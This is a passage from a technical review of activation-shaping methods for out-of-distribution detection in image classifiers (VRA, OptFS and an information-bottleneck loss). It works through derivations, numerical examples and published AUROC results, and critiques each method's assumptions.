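To see how much the three-piece approximation loses, Xu and colleagues also applied g* itself, using histograms of the actual ID and OOD data. Its AUROC on ImageNet was 99.3%, but this is less impressive than it looks because the histograms included the test pictures. With histograms of a random 1% of the data, AUROC was 96.9%, still higher than VRA-P's 94.6%. A more flexible function might therefore do better, given examples of the right OOD data. *VRA* cites this as a reason to look for better approximations. However, *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting*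 (2026), a paper on identifying radio transmitters, warns that more general shaping functions can overfit the data used to tune them.

VRA-P also sets all negative activations to zero. In tests by Zhao and colleagues its average AUROC on ViT-B/16 was only 36%. For such networks, Xu and colleagues reverse the sign of the gap for negative activations, so that the solution becomes

g*(z) = z + λ sgn(z) (1 − p₁(z)/p₀(z))

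The practical version multiplies activations between −1 and 1 by 1.5 and sets all others to −1 or 1. It raised the energy score's AUROC on ViT-B/16 from 74.3% to 85.8%, compared with 80.7% for ReAct. The reversal is an extra assumption, because the original objective treats positive and negative activations alike.

### From activations to the largest logit

VRA widens the gap between average activations, but the detector uses the energy score, which also depends on the head's weights. Xu and colleagues try to connect the two through an upper bound on the energy score that grows with the length of the feature vector. They argue that a wider gap between activations means a wider gap between the bounds. But the scores can lie anywhere below their bounds, so a wider gap between bounds does not guarantee a wider gap between scores.

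OptFS includes the weights from the start. Ignoring the bias, the largest logit is Σ wᵢzᵢ, where w is the weight vector of the winning class. Zhao and colleagues divide the range of activation values into n = 100 intervals of equal width, from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile of the training activations. The contribution of interval k is

Iₖ = Σ wᵢzᵢ, summed over the activations that fall in interval k

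These contributions add up to the largest logit, apart from activations outside the range. The shaping function multiplies every activation in interval k by a factor θₖ, so if the winning class stays the same, the new logit is

Σ θₖIₖ

Let a be the vector of average contributions for ID pictures and b the same vector for OOD pictures. The problem is to maximise the gap θ·(a − b) subject to ‖θ‖ = √n.

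The constraint is necessary because multiplying every feature by 10 would make the gap ten times as wide without changing the AUROC. Again ignoring biases, all the logits would grow by the same factor, so their order would stay the same. The constraint uses √n because that is the length of a vector of n ones, which corresponds to no shaping. Any other length would give the same ranking by largest logit, but it would change the ranking by energy score, which is not proportional to the logits.

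The solution follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For any θ of the permitted length,

θ·(a − b) ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖a − b‖ = √n ‖a − b‖

with equality only when θ points in the same direction as a − b. The best factors are therefore

θ = √n (a − b)/‖a − b‖

If no OOD data are available, Zhao and colleagues leave out b, which gives

θ = √n a/‖a‖

### An example with three intervals

Suppose we divide activations into low (below 0.8), middle (0.8 to 2.5) and high (above 2.5), and the average contributions are as follows:

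| | Low | Middle | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID average, a | −2 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| OOD average, b | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Difference, a − b | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Factors using a − b | −1.15 | 1.15 | 0.58 | |
| Factors using a only | −0.49 | 1.48 | 0.74 | |

The difference has length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, so the best factors are √3/3 times the difference. These factors widen the gap from 1 to 3√3, about 5.20. The ID average has length √(4 + 36 + 9) = 7, so the ID-only factors are √3/7 times a. These give a gap of 4.70, about 90% of the maximum.

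Applying the ID-only factors to the feature from the previous section, (1, 0.4, 4, 0, 2, 0.6), gives (1.48, −0.20, 2.97, 0, 2.97, −0.30) and raises its logit from 3.4 to 4.85. The activations of 2 and 4 become equal, much as they would after clipping.

The low activations change sign because their average contribution is negative. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a ResNet-50. Activations below about 0.5 were often multiplied by negative weights, which were more negative for ID images than for OOD images. Reversing the sign of these activations therefore raised ID logits more than OOD logits.

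The result also depends on how we divide the range. Suppose we split the middle interval into two halves that contribute 3 each. The ID average becomes (−2, 3, 3, 3), and the ID-only factors become (−0.72, 1.08, 1.08, 1.08). The middle factor was twice the high one and is now equal to it, although the data have not changed. This happens because the constraint weights every interval equally, however many activations it contains. So the OptFS solution is optimal only for a particular division of the range, and the theory does not justify the convention of using equal widths. VRA avoids this problem because its penalty is an average over ID activations.

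### Leaving out the OOD data

Zhao and colleagues justify dropping b by considering two kinds of OOD data. If OOD pictures closely resemble ID pictures, b should point in nearly the same direction as a. If OOD pictures are very different from ID pictures, their largest logits tend to be low, so b should be short. In both cases, the part of b perpendicular to a is small, so subtracting b from a should hardly change a's direction.

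They checked this on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with eight OOD datasets. For each dataset, they also computed the solution with its own b. In the table, r is the length of b divided by the length of a, and c is the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine between the two solutions is (1 − rc)/√(1 − 2rc + r²), and is approximate because the published values are rounded. AUROC is in percent.

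| OOD dataset | r | c | Cosine between solutions | AUROC using b | AUROC, ID only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 78.69 | 78.59 |
| iNaturalist | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 96.53 | 96.63 |
| SUN | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 92.90 | 92.84 |
| Places | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 90.06 | 90.15 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 92.31 | 92.54 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 70.19 | 59.33 |
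| Textures | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 95.82 | 95.48 |
| MNIST | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 99.32 | 99.34 |

The cosine between a and b is at least 0.96 on every dataset except MNIST, where it is 0.84. On seven datasets, the two solutions have nearly the same AUROC. The exception is ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because they fool classifiers, where leaving out b lowers AUROC by almost 11 points.

ImageNet-O is the exception because b is almost as long as a and points in almost the same direction, so subtracting b cancels most of a. The remaining vector is short, so even a small part of b perpendicular to a can turn it well away from a. On MNIST, the angle between a and b is larger, but b is so short that subtracting it has little effect on the direction. The approximation therefore works only if the perpendicular part is small compared with a − b, which is least likely for the OOD pictures that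 are hardest to detect.

OOD data from another source would not have helped much. When Zhao and colleagues used iNaturalist to compute b, the AUROC on ImageNet-O was still only 60.0%. Across all eight datasets, the iNaturalist solution averaged 88.1%, the same as the ID-only solution, and a solution computed with random-noise images averaged 88.2%. Mondal and colleagues still object to removing the OOD distribution, because in their theory the best shape depends on it.

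### How many intervals are needed

Most of the improvement comes with ten intervals or fewer, so the useful part of the curve seems to be fairly simple. Zhao and colleagues point out that hand-made rules such as ReAct and VRA-P are similarly simple, with two or three intervals.

A single interval (n = 1) already gives a surprisingly large improvement. The only factor is then 1, so the method just removes activations outside the chosen range, and the improvement comes from the choice of range rather than from the optimisation. In the ResNet-50, the range runs from 0 to 3.88, which removes the top 0.1% of activations, or about two of the 2,048 in a typical picture.

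With 100 intervals, removing extreme activations is no longer important. When the range covered every training activation, up to a maximum of 20.65, AUROC was 87.9%, compared with 88.1% for the standard range and 81.0% for the plain energy score. The optimised factors can apparently suppress extreme activations by themselves. Cutting off 1% at each end worked slightly better, at 88.5%, but cutting off 10% reduced AUROC to 83.6%.

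### A wider gap can mean worse detection

Neither VRA nor OptFS accounts for the spread of the scores. Suppose the contributions from two intervals are independent and normally distributed, with the same standard deviation for ID and OOD pictures. In the first interval, the ID mean exceeds the OOD mean by 2 and the standard deviation is 10. In the second, the ID mean is higher by 1 and the standard deviation is 1.

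| Factors | Gap | Standard deviation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping, (1, 1) | 3.00 | 10.05 | 58.4% |
| Widest gap, (1.26, 0.63) | 3.16 | 12.67 | 57.0% |
| Second interval only, (0, 1.41) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 76.0% |

The factors that produce the widest gap between means give more weight to the noisy interval and make detection slightly worse than it is without shaping. Ignoring that interval more than halves the gap but greatly improves detection.

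The check on eight datasets shows a mild example of this. The solution that uses b should give the wider gap because it maximises the gap, but the ID-only solution had a slightly higher AUROC on four of the datasets. RAS improved detection on ImageNet even though it narrowed the gap.

Mondal and colleagues also criticise OptFS for separating only the means of the two distributions, and propose using the KL divergence instead. Zhao and colleagues chose the gap because it makes the problem easy to solve, and do not claim that it is the right target. Their general formulation allows any performance measure, including AUROC. They suggest that log loss or hinge loss, both standard for training classifiers, might do better if real or artificial OOD data were available.

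In response, Xu and colleagues measured how much the ID and OOD distributions of the energy score overlap on ImageNet. The overlap fell from 20.3% to 12.5% after shaping. This is good evidence that VRA-P works in that setting, but it does not show that maximising the gap is generally a good way to choose a function.

### The winning class and the rest of the feature

The OptFS formula assumes that shaping does not change which class has the largest logit. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 10,000 ImageNet training images. Shaping changed this class for 6.8% of the images on ResNet-50, and for 2.8% on average across eight networks. They also alternated between computing the factors and finding the new largest-logit classes for ten rounds, which changed AUROC on ResNet-50 by only 0.02 points.

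That seems to settle the matter for ID pictures, but the count did not include any OOD pictures. Their class may change more often, because their top logits are probably closer together. When a picture's class does change, the new largest logit is higher than the formula predicts, so the formula would underestimate the picture's score.

A more serious restriction is that both VRA and OptFS transform each activation separately. ASH and RAS use an activation's rank within its image, so they can transform the same value differently in two images. No element-wise function can do this, so even the optimal element-wise function could be worse than a hand-made rule that is not element-wise. On the same ResNet-50 and eight datasets, ASH-S reached an average AUROC of 90.3%, while OptFS reached 88.6% with the energy score.

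Zhao and colleagues call this a core limitation of their method. They could compare ASH with their own curve only by averaging ASH's effect within each interval, which hides how much that effect varies between pictures. They expect that the best function of the whole feature will also be fairly simple, but finding it would require a new optimisation problem that is still practical to solve.

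## Random features and the information-theoretic loss

VRA and OptFS widen the gap between two averages but do not account for how much the values vary around them. In *A Variational Information Theoretic Approach to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mondal, Jiang and Sundaramoorthi (2025) instead compare the whole ID and OOD distributions of the shaped feature, which they also allow to be random. Their theory, which they extended in 2026, consists of a loss and an algorithm that minimises it.

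### From label to random feature

The theory starts from a chain of four variables:

Y → X → Z → Z̃

As before, Y is the ID/OOD label, X is the picture and Z is its feature. Z̃ is the new feature. Each variable depends only on the one before it. The detector doesn't have access to Y, so it must compute Z̃ the same way for ID and OOD pictures.

A shaping function gives one fixed value for each z. For example, ReAct with a threshold of 1.5 always turns an activation of 2 into 1.5. A random feature takes its value from a distribution p(z̃|z), so an activation of 2 might become 1.4 one time and 1.7 another. A shaping function is the special case in which p(z̃|z) puts all the probability on one value.

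The problem is to find the best p(z̃|z) for every z. This choice determines how the new feature is distributed among ID pictures (y = 0) and OOD pictures (y = 1):

p̃_y(z̃) = ∫ p(z̃|z) p_y(z) dz

### The divergence term

The first term of the loss measures how far apart these two distributions are. It adds the KL divergences in both directions:

D = D(p̃₀‖p̃₁) + D(p̃₁‖p̃₀)

D is the difference between the ID and OOD means of log Λ̃, where Λ̃ = p̃₀/p̃₁ is the likelihood ratio of the new feature. The objectives of VRA and OptFS are also differences between ID and OOD means, but of other quantities.

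For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, D is the square of the gap between their means divided by that standard deviation. Stretching the feature therefore has no effect, and extra scatter lowers D. The earlier example with a noisy interval and a quiet one shows the difference:

| Factors | Gap | Standard deviation | D (nats) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 3.00 | 10.05 | 0.09 | 58.4% |
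| Widest gap | 3.16 | 12.67 | 0.06 | 57.0% |
| Quiet interval only | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 76.0% |

Here D ranks the three choices in the same order as AUROC, while the gap ranks them in the reverse order. But D and AUROC can disagree, because a few pictures with overwhelming evidence can dominate D, while AUROC depends only on how many pairs are in the right order. If an activation is on for 1% of OOD pictures and never for ID pictures, D is infinite, yet the AUROC is only 50.5%. The on/off activation used earlier to introduce KL divergence has a D of only 1.27 bits but an AUROC of 70%.

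### The information bottleneck

The second term comes from *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999), which is about how to compress a signal while keeping the part that matters. A transcript of speech, for example, takes far fewer bits than the recording but keeps all the words. The standard theory of lossy compression needs a function that assigns a penalty to each kind of error. Tishby and colleagues objected that choosing this function arbitrarily means deciding arbitrarily which part of the signal matters.

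They used a second variable instead. Given a signal Z and a variable Y that one wants to know about, the compressed version Z̃ should minimise

I(Z; Z̃) − β I(Z̃; Y)

The first term is the information that Z̃ keeps about the signal, and the second is the information it keeps about Y. The constant β weights the second term, so one bit about Y offsets β bits about the signal. At β = 0, the best solution maps every signal to the same point. As β grows, the mapping becomes more detailed.

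When β is at most 1, no feature does better than a constant, because Z̃ depends on Y only through Z and so I(Z̃; Y) cannot exceed I(Z; Z̃). The β needed for a non-constant solution to do better depends on the data, and *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (2019) studies how large it must be.

Tishby and colleagues showed that the best mapping satisfies

p(z̃|z) = [p(z̃)/N(z)] × exp(−β D[p(y|z) ‖ p(y|z̃)])

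where N(z) makes the probabilities add up to one. A signal z therefore goes mostly to values z̃ that imply similar beliefs about Y. The formula is only implicit, because p(z̃) and p(y|z̃) on the right depend on the mapping on the left. Tishby and colleagues solve it by updating each of these distributions in turn.

Ando (2021), in *Deep Representation Learning with an Information-theoretic Loss*, used the bottleneck for OOD detection before Mondal and colleagues did. Ando took Y to be the class label and used the bottleneck to train the layers that produce the feature, whereas Mondal and colleagues take Y to be the ID/OOD label and leave the network unchanged.

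With this choice of Y, p(y|z) depends on z only through the likelihood ratio, so two activations with the same ratio have the same distribution of z̃. In the earlier example with normal ID and Laplace OOD activations, 0.2 and 0.67 both have a log-ratio of 0.34, so the bottleneck would treat them identically.

### The combined loss

The full loss is

L = −D + α [I(Z; Z̃) − β I(Z̃; Y)]

and the goal is to find the p(z̃|z) that minimises it. The constant α sets the weight of the bottleneck.

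Adding the divergence does not change the conclusion about merging. Suppose two features have the same likelihood ratio but different distributions of z̃. Giving both features the average of these distributions, weighted by how common each feature is, leaves p̃₀ and p̃₁ unchanged. D and I(Z̃; Y) therefore stay the same, but I(Z; Z̃) falls, so the loss falls. So without further restrictions, the best random feature depends on z only through the likelihood ratio, which agrees with the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

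### A case that can be solved by hand

Suppose ID and OOD activations both follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, and their means differ by 1. Let the new feature be Wz + b plus normal noise, also with standard deviation 1, and let β = 1. That leaves only the best slope W to find.

Within each group, Z̃ is normal with variance 1 + W², and the group means differ by W. The divergence is therefore

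D = W²/(1 + W²)

For the bottleneck, the chain rule for mutual information gives

I(Z; Z̃) = I(Z̃; Y) + I(Z; Z̃ | Y)

The last term is the information that Z̃ carries about Z when Y is already known. At β = 1 the bottleneck subtracts I(Z̃; Y) once, which leaves only this last term, ½ ln(1 + W²). The loss is then

L = −W²/(1 + W²) + (α/2) ln(1 + W²)

The offset b has no effect. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 + W² = 2/α, so α = 0.5 gives W = √3, or about 1.73. The table shows the loss at several slopes for α = 0.5, together with the AUROC of the random feature:

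| W | D | Bottleneck | Loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.33 | 69.1% |
| 1.73 | 0.75 | 0.69 | −0.40 | 73.0% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.15 | −0.32 | 74.9% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 2.31 | 0.16 | 75.9% |

A steeper slope makes the noise relatively smaller, so D rises towards 1 but never reaches it. The bottleneck term keeps growing, so a finite slope is best. If α is 2 or more, the best slope is zero, and the new feature is a constant plus noise.

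Mondal and colleagues use this case in an appendix to show that the loss has a finite optimum and would not have one without the bottleneck. For the compression term, they mistakenly calculate I(Z; Z̃ | Y) instead of I(Z; Z̃), which has the same effect as increasing β by 1. Their final expression also leaves out α and one of the two KL divergences. The optimum is still finite when these errors are corrected.

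Other values of β make the result depend on how common OOD pictures are. Let q be their share. For small slopes the bottleneck is approximately

(W²/2) × [1 − (β − 1) q(1 − q)]

So the bottleneck alone favours a constant unless β exceeds 1 + 1/(q(1 − q)). This threshold is 5 if half of all pictures are OOD and about 12 if a tenth are. Mondal and colleagues mostly use β = 10, which lies between the two, but they do not specify q.

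### Treating each activation separately

Searching directly over p(z̃|z) for the whole feature is impractical, so Mondal and colleagues use the independence assumption described earlier and also assume that each new activation depends only on the corresponding old one. The divergence D then becomes a sum with one term per activation. They also write the two mutual informations as sums, which splits the loss into separate one-dimensional problems. In practice, they use the same shaping function for every activation.

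The sum is exact for D but not for the mutual informations, because the activations are independent only given Y. Y has two possible values, so the whole feature can carry at most 1 bit about it. But if each of a ResNet-50's 2,048 activations carries 0.15 bits by itself, the sum is 307 bits.

By the chain rule, the errors in the two mutual informations cancel when β = 1, but not when β = 10, where the split loss counts largely the same evidence repeatedly. In the exact loss, once the other activations almost determine whether a picture is ID, one more activation adds almost nothing to I(Z̃; Y), so each activation would behave roughly as if β were 1. One can still use the one-dimensional loss as an objective, but it is no longer the information bottleneck of the whole feature.

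### The gradient

No closed-form solution is available even for one activation, so Mondal and colleagues use gradient descent. They first calculate how the loss responds when, for a given z, a little probability moves to a particular value z̃. This is the functional gradient. For the divergence it is, up to a term that depends only on z,

∇D = [p₀(z) − p₁(z)] log Λ̃(z̃) − p₀(z)/Λ̃(z̃) − p₁(z) Λ̃(z̃)

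Suppose that p₀(z) = 0.4 and p₁(z) = 0.2, so z is twice as common among ID pictures as among OOD pictures and has a likelihood ratio of 2. The gradient is −0.60 for values z̃ with a ratio of 1, −0.46 for a ratio of 2, and −0.62 for a ratio of 4. Only the differences between these gradients matter, so the divergence increases most if z moves to a value that also has a ratio of 2. This holds in general, because the gradient is always largest at Λ̃(z̃) = Λ(z). The divergence term therefore favours keeping each feature's likelihood ratio as it is.

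For the bottleneck the gradient is

∇IB = p(z) log [p(z̃|z)/p(z̃)] − β Σ_y p(y) p_y(z) log [p̃_y(z̃)/p(z̃)]

The first part is large when z̃ is much more common given this z than it is overall. Descent reduces this difference, making the distributions of z̃ for different z more similar. The second part favours values z̃ typical of the group z probably belongs to. The gradient of the full loss is −∇D + α∇IB.

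To get something that resembles a shaping function, Mondal and colleagues restrict the random feature to a normal distribution with mean μ(z) and standard deviation σ_c(z). The mean μ plays the role of the shaping function, and σ_c is the random spread around it. The chain rule converts the functional gradient into derivatives for these two curves:

∂L/∂μ(z) = ∫ ∇L × [(z̃ − μ)/σ_c²] p(z̃|z) dz̃

∂L/∂σ_c(z) = ∫ ∇L × (1/σ_c) [(z̃ − μ)²/σ_c² − 1] p(z̃|z) dz̃

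If ∇L is greater above the mean than below it, the first derivative is positive, so descent lowers the mean. If ∇L is greater far from the mean than close to it, the second derivative is positive, so descent narrows the spread.

### The descent algorithm

The algorithm takes the two distributions p₀ and p₁, the constants α and β, and a step size η. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose evenly spaced values zᵢ. Start with μ(zᵢ) = zᵢ, which means no shaping, and the same spread σ_c everywhere.
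2. Calculate p̃₀ and p̃₁. Each is a weighted sum of normal curves, one for every zᵢ, with weights given by p₀ or p₁.
3. For each zᵢ, choose values z̃ within at least three standard deviations of μ(zᵢ), and calculate ∇L at each of them.
4. Use these values to approximate the two integrals above.
5. Subtract η times the first derivative from μ(zᵢ) and η times the second from σ_c(zᵢ).
6. Repeat from step 2 until the curves settle.

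The published algorithm gives the divergence term a plus sign, but the formula −∇D + α∇IB gives it a minus sign. Implementations should use the formula's sign, because following the algorithm literally would push the ID and OOD distributions together. The calculation runs once, before the detector is used, and takes less than a minute on a single GPU.

Of the three parts of the loss, I(Z; Z̃) is convex in p(z̃|z), but the other two enter with a minus sign and are concave. The algorithm may therefore find only a local optimum, which can depend on the starting point. For instance, it may assign different means to two activations with the same likelihood ratio, even though the unrestricted optimum would merge them.

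### Only compression favours shaping

By the data-processing inequality, the new feature's divergence cannot exceed the original's. In the example with normal and Laplace distributions, this limit is 1.32 nats. Leaving the activation unchanged or applying any invertible function keeps the divergence at this limit. Clipping at 1 reduces it to 0.33 nats.

KL divergence has no upper limit in general, but it usually has one for a given network and given OOD data. Maximising it is therefore ill-posed, and needs regularisation, mainly because too many solutions are equally good, including no shaping at all. The upper limit is also an advantage over VRA, whose objective has no minimum for this pair of distributions.

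No shaping function can increase I(Z̃; Y) either, so both terms that measure detection are highest when the feature is left unchanged. Only the I(Z; Z̃) term, which measures how much of the original feature remains, favours changing it. If the optimum clips large activations or removes small ones, that is because doing so discards a lot of information about z while losing little about Y.

Compression may still help a simple score, but the loss doesn't measure whether it does. The loss can show which details can be discarded with the least harm, but experiments with a particular score are needed to show whether discarding them helps.

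### Why the spread is never zero

In all their simulations, Mondal and colleagues found that the best σ_c was above zero. They take this as a sign that random features are better than deterministic ones, at least as measured by the loss.

For most shapes, however, the compression term makes this outcome inevitable. If z is continuous and the new feature z̃ is a continuous, non-constant, noiseless function of it, then I(Z; Z̃) is infinite, because z̃ gives the function's value to unlimited precision. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved a similar result for whole networks. With several common activation functions and continuous inputs, the compression term is infinite for almost every choice of weights. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020)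 notes that earlier researchers obtained finite values only by rounding the activations.

Clipping doesn't avoid the problem, because it leaves every activation below the threshold unchanged. Step functions can only convey a limited amount of information, such as at most 1 bit for a function that returns only the sign of z, so they avoid it. But the algorithm starts from μ(z) = z, where the loss grows without limit as the spread shrinks.

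In the linear example, only the ratio of W to σ_c matters. With W = 1 and α = 0.5, the loss is 1.30 at σ_c = 0.01, and each further tenfold reduction in σ_c raises it by 1.15. Yet the noise makes detection worse. At the slope that minimises the loss, the random feature's AUROC is 73.0%, compared with 76.0% for the original activation.

Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, trace the preference for noise to the way the bottleneck measures compression. The mutual information can be written as

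I(Z; Z̃) = H(Z̃) − H(Z̃|Z)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The second entropy is the uncertainty about z̃ that remains when z is known, in other words the noise. Minimising the difference rewards noise directly. Strouse and Schwab replace I(Z; Z̃) with H(Z̃) and obtain a deterministic mapping. Their version would not work here without further changes, because the entropy of a continuous variable can fall to minus infinity, so the best solution would always be a constant. One would first have to limit z̃ to a finite set of values.

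The argument that the loss forces a non-zero spread requires the original divergence to be finite. It is finite for normal and Laplace OOD activations, but not for the third distribution that Mondal and colleagues study, a variant of the inverse Gaussian. With its parameter λ set to 15, this distribution's density close to the ID mean falls roughly as exp(−7.5/d), where d is the distance from that mean in ID standard deviations. This makes the divergence of the original activation infinite, so the upper limit described above imposes no constraint.

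If μ(z) = z, then as the noise spread σ_c approaches zero, the divergence grows like 4 ln(1/σ_c) and the compression term grows like α ln(1/σ_c). The loss therefore falls without limit when α is below about 4. Some of Mondal and colleagues' examples use λ = 15 and α = 3. A non-zero spread in such a case cannot be a true minimum, and presumably results from where the descent stopped or how fine the grid was.

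Noise has a better justification as a device for deriving a shaping function. Amjad and Geiger point out that without noise the bottleneck does not depend on distances, so two values count as equally distinguishable whether they are far apart or almost identical. With noise, nearby values become harder to tell apart, and the loss can favour features in which the two groups are well separated. On this view, the harm noise does to detection doesn't matter if the resulting μ is useful once the noise is removed.

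Mondal and colleagues' detector drops the noise by replacing each activation with μ(z), then passes the result to the classifier head. They leave the use of the full distribution to future work. Dropping the noise avoids the loss of AUROC, but the detector then uses a different feature from the one they optimised. If μ is continuous and not constant, the compression term for this feature is infinite. In the linear example, μ(z) ranks pictures exactly as z does for any positive slope, so the choice of W = 1.73 has no effect on the AUROC.

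### The missing score

Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that their theory explains the feature but not the score computed from it. This is a serious gap because the best shape for the feature depends on that score.

The loss can have the same value for features that need very different scores, because KL divergence and mutual information do not change when one applies an invertible function to z̃. Amjad and Geiger illustrate this with two networks that both separate two classes perfectly and have the same information bottleneck value. In one, a single threshold on the output separates the classes, while the other needs a more complicated rule.

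Restricting z̃ to a normal distribution removes most of this freedom, but not all of it. One can still shift μ, reverse its sign, or multiply both μ and σ_c by the same positive number without changing the loss. These changes matter to the classifier head. For the feature (1, 0.4, 4, 0, 2, 0.6) from the earlier sections, the following four functions have the same loss if the spread changes accordingly:

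| μ(z) | Logit |
|---|---|
| z | 3.4 |
| 2z | 6.8 |
| z + 1 | 5.0 |
| −z | −3.4 |

Adding 1 to every activation raises each class's logit by the sum of that class's weights. This sum differs between classes, so the change can alter the ranking of pictures by energy score. Reversing the sign of every activation turns evidence for a class into evidence against it. The loss does not prevent this reversal, but the algorithm avoids it in practice because it starts from μ(z) = z.

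Mondal and colleagues reply that their theory produces shapes similar to those of existing methods without assuming any particular score. This is some evidence that the loss captures something useful, since researchers tuned many of those methods for the energy score. But the loss does not determine the curve's scale or offset, which must be set another way.

Amjad and Geiger propose, as one remedy for classifiers, including the decision rule in the objective. For OOD detection, this would mean maximising the information about Y in the decision to accept or reject a picture. The energy score and its threshold would then be part of the optimisation. The compression term might become unnecessary, because a decision with two outcomes can carry at most 1 bit. But a hard decision changes only when a picture crosses the threshold, so for a finite set of pictures the objective would be flat almost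 everywhere and gradient descent would not work. To avoid this, Amjad and Geiger suggest a soft decision, which gives a probability for each outcome.

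## How the assumed OOD distribution sets the shape

Given assumed distributions for ID and OOD activations, the loss determines a curve μ(z), the mean of the random feature. Mondal and colleagues keep the ID distribution Gaussian, which they consider a good approximation of real features, and try three OOD distributions. They compare the resulting curves with existing rules to infer the assumptions about OOD data behind each rule.

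### The three derived curves

The table shows the main settings, all with β = 10. Its last column gives the AUROC of the ideal detector for a single activation, which measures how far apart the assumed distributions are.

| OOD distribution | ID activations | OOD activations | Derived mean for positive activations | Ideal AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Mean −0.5, standard deviation 0.5 | Mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.5 | Rises, then falls or flattens | 92% |
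| Laplace | Mean 0, standard deviation 0.66 | Mean 0, scale 1 | Zero, then a jump, a linear rise and flattening | 64.5% |
| Inverse Gaussian | Mean 0, standard deviation 0.66 | Average distance of 3.3 ID standard deviations from the ID mean | Similar to Laplace | 97% |

The inverse Gaussian is a skewed distribution over positive numbers. Mondal and colleagues apply it to d, the distance of an activation from the ID mean in ID standard deviations:

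p(d) = √(λ/2πd³) × exp(−λ(d − m)²/(2m²d))

with m = 3.3 and λ = 15. This puts OOD activations mostly where ID activations are rare, and they suggest it as a generic choice when nothing is known about the OOD data. It is very optimistic, however. If 2,048 independent activations each had an AUROC of 97%, OOD detection would be trivial.

The likelihood ratios suggest why small activations become zero in two of the cases. With the Laplace distribution, the log-ratio stays between 0.19 and 0.41 for all activations with magnitude below 0.87. About 81% of ID activations and 58% of OOD activations fall in this range, so merging them discards a lot of detail but little evidence about whether an activation is ID or OOD. With the inverse Gaussian, small activations are almost certainly ID. The ratio favours ID by about 8,000 to 1 at an activation of 0.33, and by more as activations approach zero. In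 the Gaussian case, the log-ratio changes at the same rate everywhere, so it has no such range to merge.

Mondal and colleagues attribute the zeroing of small activations to the heavier tails of the OOD distribution. But their Gaussian case also differs from the other two in having different ID and OOD means. Two Gaussians with the same mean and different spreads would also have a nearly constant ratio around zero, so they might produce the same flat region. The parameters matter within each family too. With other means and spreads, the Gaussian case gives negative outputs for small activations, as OptFS does.

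### From a falling tail to clipping

The constant α, which weights the information bottleneck, controls what happens to large activations. In the Gaussian case with α = 1, the curve falls, so a large activation gets a lower value than a moderate one. As α increases, the slope of the tail approaches zero and the curve begins to resemble clipping. The same happens with the other two distributions. In the Laplace case, a larger α also widens the range of activations that become zero.

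Strong compression should produce a flat tail. The best new values for an activation depend only on how likely that activation is to be OOD. In the Gaussian case, if ID and OOD pictures are equally common, this probability is 88% for an activation of 0.5, 98% for 1 and 99.97% for 2. Strong compression makes the new values overlap so much that none of them can be such strong evidence for OOD, so giving the new values for 1 and 2 different means gains almost nothing. This reasoning applies whenever large activations are almost certainly OOD, as they are under all three distributions.

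### A case where shaping cannot help

The Gaussian case is a useful test because the best detector is known. The two distributions have the same standard deviation, so the squared terms in the log-likelihood ratio cancel:

log Λ(z) = −4z

The ideal detector therefore ranks activations by z, treating lower values as more in-distribution. Its AUROC is 92.1%, and no shaping function can improve on it. But the derived mean rises and then falls, so it gives the same value to activations with very different likelihood ratios. If the curve peaks at 1 and is symmetric around that point, it gives the same value to activations of 0.5 and 1.5, although the likelihood ratio favours OOD by 7 to 1 at 0.5 and by about 400 to 1 at 1.5.

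How much this costs depends on where the curve turns. Suppose that the output equals z up to a turning point, and then either stays constant or falls as fast as it rose. Ranking by the output gives these AUROCs:

| Turning point | Constant afterwards (clipping) | Falling afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 1.0 | 92.1% | 91.9% |
| 0.5 | 91.9% | 85.5% |

Clipping is nearly harmless here, while a falling tail can do real damage if it starts among the bulk of the OOD activations.

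Neither term that rewards separation can explain the fall, since both are highest when the feature is left unchanged. Compression doesn't fully explain it either. If the spread σ_c is the same for all activations, a continuous mean cannot rise and then fall at a true minimum of the loss, because as an activation becomes more likely to be OOD, the evidence for OOD from its best new values cannot weaken on average. Activations of 0.5 and 1.5 could share a mean only if their spreads differed.

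The spread may therefore contain evidence that is no longer in the mean, which a detector that keeps only μ would discard. Or the descent may not have reached a true minimum. The sign error in the published algorithm could also be the cause, if the code contains it too. Whichever explanation is right, the curve's downward turn shows that a low loss does not guarantee that μ alone is a good feature.

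The objective of VRA also produces a rise and a fall for these distributions, but for a different reason. Its solution is

g*(z) = z + λ(1 − exp(4z))

where λ is now VRA's weight on the gap between means. With λ = 0.01, the function rises until z is about 0.80 and then drops steeply, reaching −27.8 at z = 2. VRA tries to make ID values higher than OOD values, so it lowers large activations because they are evidence for OOD. The initial rise comes from the penalty that keeps g* close to z.

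### What existing rules might assume

Mondal and colleagues infer that ReAct and OptFS may implicitly assume Gaussian OOD features, with strong compression for ReAct and weak compression for OptFS. VRA and ASH set small activations to zero, so they seem to assume OOD distributions with heavier tails. If this is right, someone who knew roughly what OOD activations looked like could choose a rule to match.

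The inference works only if other assumptions would not lead to the same shapes. Clipping does not meet this condition, because Mondal and colleagues find it under all three distributions when α is large. ReAct is instead linked to the Gaussian case because it leaves small activations unchanged. But the ReAct paper explained its rule with a skewed OOD distribution that had a heavier right tail than the ID distribution, not with a Gaussian one.

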